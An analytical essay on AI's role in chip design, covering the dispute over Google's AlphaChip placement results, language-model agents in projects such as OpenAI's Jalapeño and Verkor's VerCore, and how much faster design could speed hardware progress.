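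Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the results of *Stronger Baselines* and of Cheng and colleagues with a close reading of the original paper. He concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that the paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Goldie and colleagues reply that he had no new data and did not disclose that he had co-authored *Stronger Baselines* or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. A magazine published a version of his article in 2024, and its publisher has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Whatever the outcome, Markov's analysis shouldn't count as a third independent test, because it relies on the other two.

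*Nature* began its own investigation in September 2023 and retracted Kahng's commentary, because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. A year later it published an addendum to the Google paper that described the method in more detail and introduced the name AlphaChip. Google also released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as telling them that little in the paper needed correcting.

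The journal stood by the paper, but that isn't the same as another laboratory getting the same results. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that researchers had not been able to verify Google's claims. He did not think anyone could call the claims wrong, but said Google could have published results on public test designs. The magazine asked Google for such results and did not get them. Google had published some results on public designs, including Ariane, a small open-source processor, but no broad comparison with the commercial tools.

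### The authors' reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their response in November 2024. They complained mainly that Cheng and colleagues had not run AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper described, and most of the differences would have made AlphaChip look worse.

The most serious difference was the lack of pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare it to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that has never seen a game. On Ariane, an untrained agent took 48 hours to approach the quality a pre-trained one reached in six. The objection is reasonable, since learning from experience was supposed to be the method's main advantage, but a note that Cheng and colleagues found in Google's public code weakens it. In the note, from January 2022, Google reported that training from scratch on Ariane gave results comparable to or better than the pre-trained ones in the paper. The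 *Nature* paper also showed the benefit of pre-training only in the proxy cost and the time taken, not in the final measurements of the chip.

Cheng and colleagues had also used less computing. They used 26 processes to collect training examples, compared with Google's 512, and eight graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also looked at the available training records for four of the test designs and concluded that the agent hadn't finished learning on any of them. In two cases its error was still falling when training stopped, and in the other two it had jumped partway through.

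The test chips also used older 45- and 12-nanometre processes, whereas Google was designing for 7 nanometres and below. Below about 10 nanometres, factories often have to print one layer in several passes, which makes wiring problems appear at lower densities. The balance between congestion and density in the reward might therefore need adjusting for older chips. Goldie and colleagues had asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the 45-nanometre results but had not received them.

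### A second test

In December 2025, after two rounds of peer review, an engineering journal accepted a much larger study that Cheng and colleagues had designed to meet these objections. They trained AlphaChip both from scratch and from Google's pre-trained version. They used 256 processes to collect examples, doubled the recommended length of training, and tried again if training still failed. They kept to eight GPUs because Google had recommended that setup in a later paper and reported that more collecting processes made training faster without improving the result.

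The improved annealing program runs as 80 copies at once, each from a different starting point. Nine times during the run, the program replaces all the other arrangements with the eight best, so that no copy continues from a poor position. The run takes less than 12 hours on one server and uses a quarter as many processors as in 2023.

The tests used three processor designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220, and MemPool Group with 324. Each design came in 45-, 12- and 7-nanometre versions, making nine tests. After each method placed the macros, the same commercial software placed the standard cells, routed the wires and measured the result.

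The table gives the final length of wire for each method compared with pre-trained AlphaChip, which counts as 100. Lower is better.

| Test | Annealing | Commercial placer | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 80 | 81 | 94 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 89 | 84 | 104 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 87 | 83 | 116 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 87 | 70 | 78 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 87 | 66 | 71 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 82 | 69 | 73 |
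| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 102 | 91 | 96 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 102 | 86 | 93 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm | 99 | 85 | 90 |

Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine tests and a lower proxy cost in six. AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost on all three versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. By Cheng and colleagues' count, it also had better total negative slack in six of the nine tests. These differences varied a lot in size. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip's total negative slack was about half of annealing's, but on the 7-nanometre version it was more than three times annealing's.

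The commercial placer from Cadence, a design software company, beat AlphaChip's wirelength every time, by 9% to 34%. Human experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of the six tests with the two larger designs. They took less than 12 hours per design, compared with the months in Google's account, but these designs didn't have to go into a real product.

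Cheng and colleagues also ran the only TPU-era test case that Google has made public, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, so Cheng's team had evidently trained it properly. Annealing reached 0.750 and needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip.

They then joined four copies of this design to make one with 532 macros, because the *Nature* addendum had mentioned that Google used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded when pre-trained, which supports Goldie and colleagues' point that experience matters. The pre-trained version took 189 hours, though, while annealing took ten and used 12% less wire. AlphaChip did cope slightly better with the increase in size, as its wirelength grew to 3.7% more than four times the original, compared with 6.4% more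 for annealing.

AlphaChip used far more computing than the older tools. Cheng and colleagues counted one GPU as ten CPUs, the rate implied by the *Nature* paper. By that measure, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, compared with 896 for annealing and 2.6 for the commercial placer. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36.

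Google's own runs may have used much less computing time. The *Nature* paper describes six hours on 16 workers, each with one GPU and ten CPUs. At the same exchange rate, that is about 1,900 CPU-hours, plus 19,200 for pre-training that Google could reuse. Even so, that is hundreds of times what the commercial placer needed for BlackParrot. But $2,100 is small next to the cost of designing a chip, so a company would gladly pay it if the layout were better.

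Reliability may be a bigger practical problem. When Cheng and colleagues repeated runs with the same design, settings and machine, AlphaChip's training sometimes failed, while annealing gave exactly the same answer every time. They also pre-trained their own version of AlphaChip on flipped and shifted copies of Ariane, but it learned no faster than a version without pre-training and produced worse placements than Google's released version.

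### A better search for the wrong thing

The results for BlackParrot at 7 nanometres suggest a weakness that better training would not fix, because the proxy cost that AlphaChip minimizes can favour a worse layout. AlphaChip had a much lower proxy cost than the human experts, 0.908 against 1.186, but the experts' placement needed 27% less wire in the finished layout and had a quarter of the total negative slack.

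Annealing, which minimizes the same proxy cost, had the same problem. Its proxy cost of 0.808 was the lowest of all the methods, but its layout still needed about 11% more wire than the human one. In this case, the choice of what to minimize mattered more than the choice between RL and annealing.

Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip placements of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with fairly low proxy costs. In roughly 70% of pairs, the placement with the lower proxy cost had the shorter final wiring. Proxy cost had almost no relationship to delays.

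Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar point about the 2023 study by saying that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. They gave the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word. They also objected that the study had looked only at placements with low proxy costs. That objection is fair, because a measure can separate good placements from terrible ones while failing to rank the good ones. But designers have to choose between good placements, and the BlackParrot results don't depend on a narrow selection.

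*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that a good placement depends not only on wirelength but also on factors such as power delivery and electrical behaviour. It proposes learning the reward from human experts' placements instead of writing it as a formula. It also repeats the complaint that AlphaChip needs too many examples because it gets a reward only at the end of each placement.

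### How far the second test settles it

Cheng and colleagues answered most of the objections that Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean had raised. It is now hard to argue that AlphaChip lost only because it hadn't been pre-trained or because the chips were too old. AlphaChip also lost on a test case that Google had supplied.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method as *Nature* published it, and Google no longer uses quite that method. Goldie and colleagues recommend replacing the force model with DREAMPlace, a newer program for placing standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left this hybrid out of the main comparison because they wanted to evaluate the original claim, not a mixture of RL with other techniques that already worked well. At a reviewer's request, they ran a few experiments with the hybrid and put the results online, but the reviewers eventually advised against including them in the article.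 Leaving the hybrid out makes sense for judging whether *Nature* published a sound claim, but it means readers can learn little from the main comparison about how good Google's current tool is.

Nobody outside Google can pre-train AlphaChip on the company's full collection of chip designs or compare it with other tools on a TPU. The released version was pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and the public designs may differ from those blocks more than TPUs differ from one another. The 7-nanometre versions of the three processors use an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process rather than a real factory's process.

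The test may also have favoured the commercial placer. Cheng and colleagues prepared each circuit using a Cadence program that chose and connected the gates after Cadence's placer had positioned the macros. The other methods therefore received a circuit tuned to that arrangement, and the Cadence program that contains the placer also produced the final measurements. This could explain part of the commercial placer's lead, but not why annealing and the human experts did so well, since they worked from the same circuits as AlphaChip.

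By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no journal or conference paper in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results. Thomas Andersen, who leads work on AI at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use RL in the core algorithms of design software had not really worked. His company competes with AlphaChip, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. The same is true of the opinions of Goldie and Mirhoseini, who have since founded a chip design company, Ricursive Intelligence.

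I think both sides are probably partly right. With Google's data and engineers, AlphaChip probably makes good TPU layouts, and may well beat what those engineers would otherwise have produced. The published method doesn't generally beat older tools on other people's chips. The 2020 blind study is the main reason to hesitate, and Google could remove much of the doubt by running its current version on the public designs.

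### What either outcome means for Moore's law

If all of Google's claims are correct, AlphaChip saves weeks of work on one stage of design and shortens the wiring by about 3% on the five blocks in the *Nature* paper. That is less than the roughly 10% that IBM's researchers credited to annealing on their mainframe module. The two figures come from very different hardware, but AlphaChip's gain is consistent with what earlier placement software achieved. Because shorter wires don't shrink transistors, the effect on Moore's law in the strict sense would be slight.

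AlphaChip closes a loop because its layouts go into the TPUs on which Google trains its AI models. Its creators wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that they hoped for a "symbiotic relationship" between AI and hardware. The strength of the loop depends on how much AlphaChip improves the next TPU and how much that TPU improves the next AlphaChip. A small saving in wire gives little reason to think the loop is strong.

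If the critics are right instead, the effect on hardware has been even smaller, because Google could have produced layouts at least as good with software already on the market. That would be a reason not to assume that a method will improve chip design just because it uses AI and a lot of computing. But it would show only that this method, with this reward, did no better than the alternatives, not that AI can't do the job.

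In both cases AlphaChip looks like another of the design tools the industry has been adopting since the 1970s. People still decide what the chip should do, write its RTL, check that the logic is correct and choose what the agent should minimize. So the claim that AI design is already part of the old trend holds up well for this one system. We can infer much less from AlphaChip about an AI system that could also take over those jobs.

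## What have language models and AI agents done in chip design so far?

Language models have started to do some of the jobs that AlphaChip left to people. They can write RTL, write tests for it and suggest ways to make a circuit smaller. Companies increasingly use them as agents, which run design software, read the results and try again until the design meets a target. The best evidence so far comes from projects where people still did much of the design. With one small exception, the projects that gave AI most of the work have got no further than simulations, layouts and reprogrammable chips.

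### Single circuits

In 2025 Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to change one arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the TPU change as a simplification of the circuit's Verilog, a common language for writing RTL.

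IBM's synthesis programs were already replacing groups of gates with smaller equivalents in the 1980s, but they applied rules that engineers had written. AlphaEvolve can try any change that Verilog can express, as long as something checks that the circuit still gives the right answers. Small arithmetic circuits suit this approach because software can often prove that two of them compute the same function.

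Nvidia uses AI more widely. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* covers a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who described models that design circuits, verify designs and test new layouts. Dally hopes that a model will one day design a new graphics processor by itself in a couple of days. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* says that Nvidia trains specialised models on its own RTL and engineering documents, which EDA software vendors can't see. Nvidia distinguishes this use of AI from autonomous chip design. The tools are probably useful because of this private data, but outsiders can't easily test them without it, as with AlphaChip.

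### What the tool makers claim

The large EDA companies added machine learning to their products in the early 2020s, before language models became popular. An engineer gives such a tool a finished design, constraints, and targets for power, performance and area. The tool tries many ways of placing and routing the design, using what it learned from earlier runs to choose what to try next. In 2023 and 2024, Synopsys and Cadence each announced that customers had completed hundreds of chip designs with these tools.

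These are the vendors' own figures. They show that customers use the tools, but not how much time the tools save or how much they improve the chips. The newest products can also write RTL and run several design programs in sequence, changing the design after each step.

Cognichip, a startup, claims that its models can turn a specification into RTL, then check and optimize the RTL, and that this cuts some work from months to days. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, the company says it has worked on more than 40 customer projects, including some at the chipmakers Renesas and SiTime. It has trained its models on more than ten million examples, some of them synthetic. For one evaluation, an unnamed customer supplied an existing 55-page specification of the chip's internal organisation. Writing such a document is a large part of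 design and involves many of the hardest decisions, so the models did not have to make those decisions.

According to Elektroniktidningen's Swedish report *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, starts even later in the process, once the specification, architecture, RTL and verification are finished. It wants to speed up everything from logic synthesis to the final checks before tape-out, and plans to train its AI on many kinds of chip instead of only Google's AI processors. Investors gave it $35 million and then, four months after its founding, another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

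Elektroniktidningen attributes the funding partly to AlphaChip's results at Google, and repeats a claim that AlphaChip cut development from years to hours. Google's own claim covered only macro placement, and even that is disputed. The valuation reflects what investors expect, but it isn't evidence that Ricursive's tools work.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, an accelerator for running trained AI models (inference), is probably the best-documented case of language models helping to design a complete, manufactured chip. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled it in June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

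People chose the architecture of Jalapeño, OpenAI's custom AI chip. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company's models explored ways of implementing that architecture, sped up the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and optimized arithmetic circuits. The team combined an internal model with XLS, a hardware language that is higher-level than ordinary RTL and is compiled into it. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers OpenAI's talk at the August conference, reports that the team was making major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Late changes normally take a lot of work, because engineers have to repeat their checks and much of the layout. XLS probably made such changes easier by itself, so AI may not be the only reason the team could make them.

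#### Nine months from when?

OpenAI says that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Its two announcements don't give calendar dates, but a slide from the Hot Chips talk puts the architecture concept in late 2024 and tape-out in late 2025. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date tape-out to November 2025 in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. ServeTheHome counts the nine months from the first RTL, which would put the first RTL in about February 2025.

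In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said the team "started that work" in November 2025, which can't mean the design if the chip taped out that month. He also said the first chips came online in May 2026. That agrees with Shan and colleagues, who wrote in late August that OpenAI had been working with real chips for only three months. The Hot Chips slide shows OpenAI's coding system, Codex, running in early 2026, which is harder to reconcile with a first chip in May. The most consistent timeline is a concept in late 2024, first RTL in early 2025, tape-out in November and working chips the following spring.

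Ho says that the old baseline was 18 months to two years, often with parts of an earlier design to build on. Jalapeño's nine months would be half that or less, but Ho doesn't say where the baseline starts. Jalapeño took about a year counting from the architecture concept, and 16 months counting from hiring the team. Depending on which starting point matches the baseline, the saving could be anything from about a tenth to well over half.

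#### How much of the speed came from AI?

OpenAI names three causes: close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, and AI models that sped up parts of the work. Silicon implementation usually means physical design, the stage that turns logic into a layout. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) says OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. So Broadcom, an experienced outside company, did much of the work that is normally slow for a new chip team.

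Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI accelerated the design, but they also credit the money OpenAI spent, its skilled team and its pragmatic decisions. The team left out stacked chips and optical connections inside the package, which are difficult and relatively new. Ho also stresses the quality of the engineers and says that AI replaced none of them. He says they used the standard EDA tools for the final checks because there is no real alternative. He won't promise that the next chip will take nine months, but he expects it to go faster than it would without AI.

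Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so there is no direct way to separate these causes. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, a summary of a Business Insider article, gives a rare indication of how much time AI saved. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models had shortened the schedule by weeks. Experts had expected many of the improvements, but the models found about twenty that would have taken people another month. This account is second-hand and covers only the search for optimizations. If it is roughly right, that search explains only a small part of the nine to fifteen months between Jalapeño and Ho's old baseline.

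The chip taped out in November was only a first version. OpenAI has since revised it, and Shan and colleagues report that the revision, which was already being manufactured in August, does about 25% more work per watt. Tom's Hardware suggests that such a large improvement may mean there were oversights in the original design, by people or AI.

#### What the percentages measure

OpenAI also compared AI-assisted parts of the chip with human baselines. These comparisons are more informative than the nine-month figure because they separate AI's contribution from Broadcom's and from decisions about the whole chip.

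| Part | What it does | Reported gain | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies 16-bit numbers | 56% | PPA, not broken down |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results | 21% | PPA, not broken down |
| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% | PPA, not broken down |
| Matrix units | Multiply whole tables of numbers | 10% | Less area |
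| SIMD units | Apply one instruction to many numbers at once | 8% | Less area |

Tom's Hardware and ServeTheHome both describe the 56% as an improvement in PPA, which could mean power, performance, area or some combination. A 56% cut in the multiplier's area would be a larger gain than 56% more work in the same area, which would reduce the area needed for a given amount of work by only 36%.

The area figures are clearer but also incomplete. Shan and colleagues say the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the initial ones, but that OpenAI didn't specify the manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature it assumed. A circuit runs faster at a higher voltage, so a fair comparison has to hold these conditions constant. The word "initial" also leaves unclear whether the human baseline was the engineers' best work or their first attempt, which would leave easier improvements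 to find.

Even the clear gains are small as a share of the whole chip. If the matrix units had taken up 30% of Jalapeño and the SIMD units 10%, the two reductions would together save just under 4% of its area. OpenAI says it used AI's improvements to fit more computing onto the chip, which is useful but doesn't make transistors smaller.

#### A fast chip, and faster software

Jalapeño seems to work well. In OpenAI's tests on three publicly available language models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI supplied the numbers, but Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because Jalapeño has a newer type of memory and its real competitor is Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Compared with early Rubin results, Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt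 and nearly the same output per dollar. The tests don't measure how much AI contributed to the chip's quality.

AI's contribution to the chip's software is easier to see. A kernel is a program for one of the heavy calculations inside a language model, and engineers usually tune it by hand for each chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions its human experts wrote. That is a larger gain than any of the area reductions and required no new chip, but OpenAI points out that it doesn't apply to the full model. Shan and colleagues saw the system's throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks.

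OpenAI says that earlier models helped design the chip and that its latest models help program it. The circuits were finished by November 2025, so they can't show what the models of 2026 could do if they worked on a design from the beginning.

### From a short specification to a layout

The startup Verkor tried to automate much more of the process. In December 2025, it gave its system a 219-word description of a simple processor and let it work for 12 hours. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the system produced complete layouts for several versions of the processor, called VerCore. People had already made some of the main decisions in the description, which specified the open-standard RISC-V instruction set and a five-stage pipeline, and limited the average number of clock ticks per instruction.

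The system wrote the RTL for each part and tested it, then ran whole programs on a simulation of the processor. It compared every result with Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and investigated any difference. In one case it found that the processor was executing instructions it should have discarded after a jump. Once the logic worked, the system read timing reports from ordinary EDA software and rewrote the RTL to shorten the slowest paths.

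VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, a little below the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. Krishna and colleagues report that it scored about the same as a mid-2011 Intel Celeron budget processor on CoreMark, a small standard test. But VerCore is only a processor core, without the caches and other parts of a full chip. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody has manufactured it and that its layout relies on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process.

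Krishna and colleagues report that the models sometimes treated RTL like software that runs one line after another, although all the parts of a circuit work at once. The system once predicted that using fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path on the chip. Timing reports eventually corrected such mistakes, but the detours used up computing time. When the description left out the limit on clock ticks per instruction, the processor was sometimes much slower. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced human architects are still needed. According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, they estimate that a production-ready design would take five to ten experts.

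*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* had already reported a very short design time in 2023. It described a program that generated a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and outputs in less than five hours. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s. The researchers compared those five hours with about 5,000 hours of human work on an equivalent design. Three years later, Ho still gave 18 to 24 months as the usual time for a commercial chip, so the time it takes to generate a small processor is evidently a poor guide to how quickly companies can bring out large ones.

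### A design the models could not have copied

Some people in the industry objected that many RISC-V processor designs are freely available online, so the models behind VerCore had probably seen similar ones during training. Verkor's team dismissed this as specious, but their next project answers it better. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked an improved version of the system to build hardware for TurboQuant, which Google had announced in March 2026 as a method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it writes. They knew of no existing hardware for it.

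The system started with the TurboQuant paper, a software version of the paper's method, and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours it planned, wrote and checked an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. It also laid out the design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. FPGAs are much slower than chips made for one purpose, but they let a team try out a design without paying for a factory run. The accelerator met the modest 125 MHz target in the instructions. The instructions also excluded all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

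The models could still have borrowed familiar parts of the accelerator, such as floating-point adders, from designs they had seen before. But the AI system worked out how to combine them for TurboQuant. It also handled unfamiliar problems, such as when it found that its circuit for exponentials was too inaccurate in some cases and replaced the formula with a better one.

Krishna and colleagues wanted to test the accelerator on a real language model with an input of 32,000 tokens, but they had too few simulation servers to go beyond 64. When an agent writes RTL in days, slow simulation accounts for more of the remaining delay. If that pattern spreads, computing will take a larger share of the design effort, and that kind of change in α could bend the curve.

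### Redwood and Frostbite

The startup Architect Labs makes the boldest claims. Its backers include Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. In August 2026 the company announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models on small devices. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification and an AI system produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs, the software that controls the chip and the kernels that run on it. When the architects changed the specification, a new version was ready in less than 48 hours.

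Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* explains that Redwood runs on an AMD FPGA, so it has gone further than a simulation. A Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), states that Redwood's small version produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano on the same small language model. Architect Labs expects a manufactured version to produce 49 tokens per second on about half the Jetson's power, which would give it 3.4 times the performance per watt.

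The projected speed is about four times the measured one, and the Nvidia chip's clock speed (1,020 MHz) is also about four times Redwood's on the FPGA (250 MHz). The projection therefore in effect assumes that Redwood could run at roughly Nvidia's clock speed without losing any efficiency per clock cycle. That is possible, but memory often limits how fast a chip can run language models, and raising the clock speed doesn't make memory faster. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, also points out that the claim concerns just one of Nvidia's products for small devices.

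The company says its tests covered 95% of the code and of the listed functions, and that the first version it moved to the FPGA showed no errors. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, so it can be high even if an AI system misunderstands the specification and writes the same mistake into both the circuit and the tests. VerCore's tests were stronger in this respect because people had written Spike independently, before the project began.

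Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and had it search for improvements to Redwood's own operations. The model found several, in both timing and the kernels. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement. It is a small feedback loop, although the improvements didn't lead to a noticeably better model that then found more improvements.

AI had more freedom in designing Frostbite, a later processor from the same company. People chose 25 programs that the processor should run well, and AI agents chose the architecture after reading research papers and building models of several ideas. They picked an unusual idea from 1990, in which a program is a network of connected points and the processor computes by rewriting pairs of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that in simulation Frostbite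 did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core that the company can't name for legal reasons. On the 15 programs that the agents had not used to tune the design, it did 3.83 times as much.

Reporting those 15 programs separately makes the result more credible, because the agents could otherwise have fitted the design to the test. But nobody outside the team can repeat the comparison, because the other core is not named. Early estimates can also change a lot. Frostbite reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the finished layout, and the team threw away the agents' original 141-page plan because many of its numbers were physically unrealistic. Redwood's projected figures have not yet been corrected in a comparable way.

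### Tape-outs and common tests

An agent can also produce a design that works correctly but is too slow to be worth manufacturing. *Argus* (2026) describes an accelerator called ACE-2, for which an agent system wrote the specification, RTL and tests. In simulation, the circuit ran a small language model and generated two tokens in about 1.24 billion clock ticks. If all those ticks went to generating the tokens, a physical chip running at 1 GHz would take more than half a second per token. Redwood needs about 21 million ticks per token for a model of similar size, about a thirtieth as many. *Argus* lists layout, tape-out and an FPGA prototype among the steps not yet done.

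The exception that reached tape-out was a small personal project, described in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). Working evenings and weekends, one person directed a group of AI agents to produce a complete system, from application to chip, in about five weeks, with each layer verified to a stated standard. The design went to a shuttle, a factory run that many small projects share to reduce costs. Teams of experts had previously taken years to build comparable verified systems, though those were often larger. The project is good evidence that AI lets one person do much more alone, though it builds on work that began forty years earlier, including a theorem from 1990.

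Most of these results come from the people who built the system, tested on a design they chose. Researchers have therefore created shared problem sets for comparing methods. In a controlled study on one such set, CVDP, agents working in a loosely structured loop sometimes wrote worse Verilog than a carefully prompted model that answered once. The survey that describes this study also covers more structured systems. One pairs a model trained on RTL with a general reasoning model. Another coordinates six specialised agents and leaves some of the logic simplification to conventional exact methods.

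*CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites two newer benchmarks, ChipBench and HSCO-Bench. HSCO-Bench covers designing hardware and software together. But *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* finds that hardly anyone has evaluated these methods on AI accelerators. How well they would handle the memory systems and arithmetic of chips like Jalapeño is largely untested.

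## How much would faster chip design speed up hardware progress?

Faster chip design would bring each new chip to market sooner, which is a one-time gain. After that, hardware would keep improving at its old rate unless designers also learned more each year or factories shrank transistors faster. How much designers could add depends partly on how much of the recent progress in AI chips came from their work.

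### Where the recent gains came from

The peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about 5,000-fold in twelve years, from the K20X to the B200. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks this gain into factors that multiply to 4,800.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32× | Chip designers and the people who train models |
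| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5× | Chip designers |
| Process technology, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3× | Factories |
| Skipping zeros in the model | 2× | Chip designers and the people who train models |
| More silicon in each chip | 2× | Chip designers, factories and packaging firms |

Shorter numbers helped most, because AI models tolerate rough arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 should make a chip eight times faster, not 32. But a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so the gain can be larger than the rule suggests.

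The new instructions reduced the share of energy spent on overhead. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules of energy, while a single multiply-and-add uses 1.5. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules on arithmetic, so overhead is only 22% of the total.

The factor of three for process technology probably understates what factories contributed. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion. The B200 is larger, but it still has roughly ten times as many transistors per square millimetre. Designers used many of the extra transistors for the new arithmetic units, so one could credit part of the gain from those units to either factories or designers.

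Epoch AI, whose measurements cover more manufacturers, finds that with numbers kept at 16 bits, the performance of AI hardware grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. It credits both manufacturing and specialised design. Without that restriction, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Most of the easy gains from shorter numbers were gone by 2025, according to the institute's guide. A format can't go below one bit, so only two halvings are left after 4 bits, and by its rule of thumb they would give at most another factor of four.

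Buyers care more about performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as progress. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the older H100, although TSMC makes both on closely related versions of the same process. So designers, with help from better packaging, can improve performance per dollar a lot without a new process node.

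Faster arithmetic is also less useful if a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of specialised chips, estimates how much smaller transistors help an AI workload when memory speed stays the same. It divides the running time into shares limited by memory (*m*), by computing (*c*) and by other delays (*d*), and speeds up each one separately:

speedup = 1/(m/s_m + c/s_c + d/s_d).

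One example is a language model that spends 26% of its time on memory, 64% on computing and 10% on delays. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the computing part 14.5 times as fast. If the delays shrink by a factor of 2.6 and memory doesn't improve, the overall speedup is 1/(0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or about 2.9. With infinitely fast computing and no delays, it would still be only 3.8. The article's estimate for moving from 7 to 3 nanometres is just 1.45.

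Memory does improve, but chip designers depend on other companies for that. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC joins it to the processor in one package. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the connections between chips. Both totals also depend on how many chips companies bought, but the gap suggests that memory and connections improved faster than arithmetic speed.

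### A head start or a faster rate

Suppose hardware improves by 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it about every two years. Suppose also that designers build each chip around the best technology available when they start, and that design time falls from 24 months to 9. Each chip then reaches the market 15 months, or 1.25 years, sooner. On any given date, buyers can get a chip that is better by a factor of

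exp(0.35 × 1.25) ≈ 1.55

than the one they would otherwise have had. A year later the chips are 42% better in both cases, so the advantage is still 1.55. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves 15 months to the left and keeps its slope.

The change can look like acceleration while it is under way. If the industry takes two years to adopt the faster methods, growth runs at about 57% a year during those two years, then returns to 35%. Anyone who extrapolated from those two years would badly overestimate later progress.

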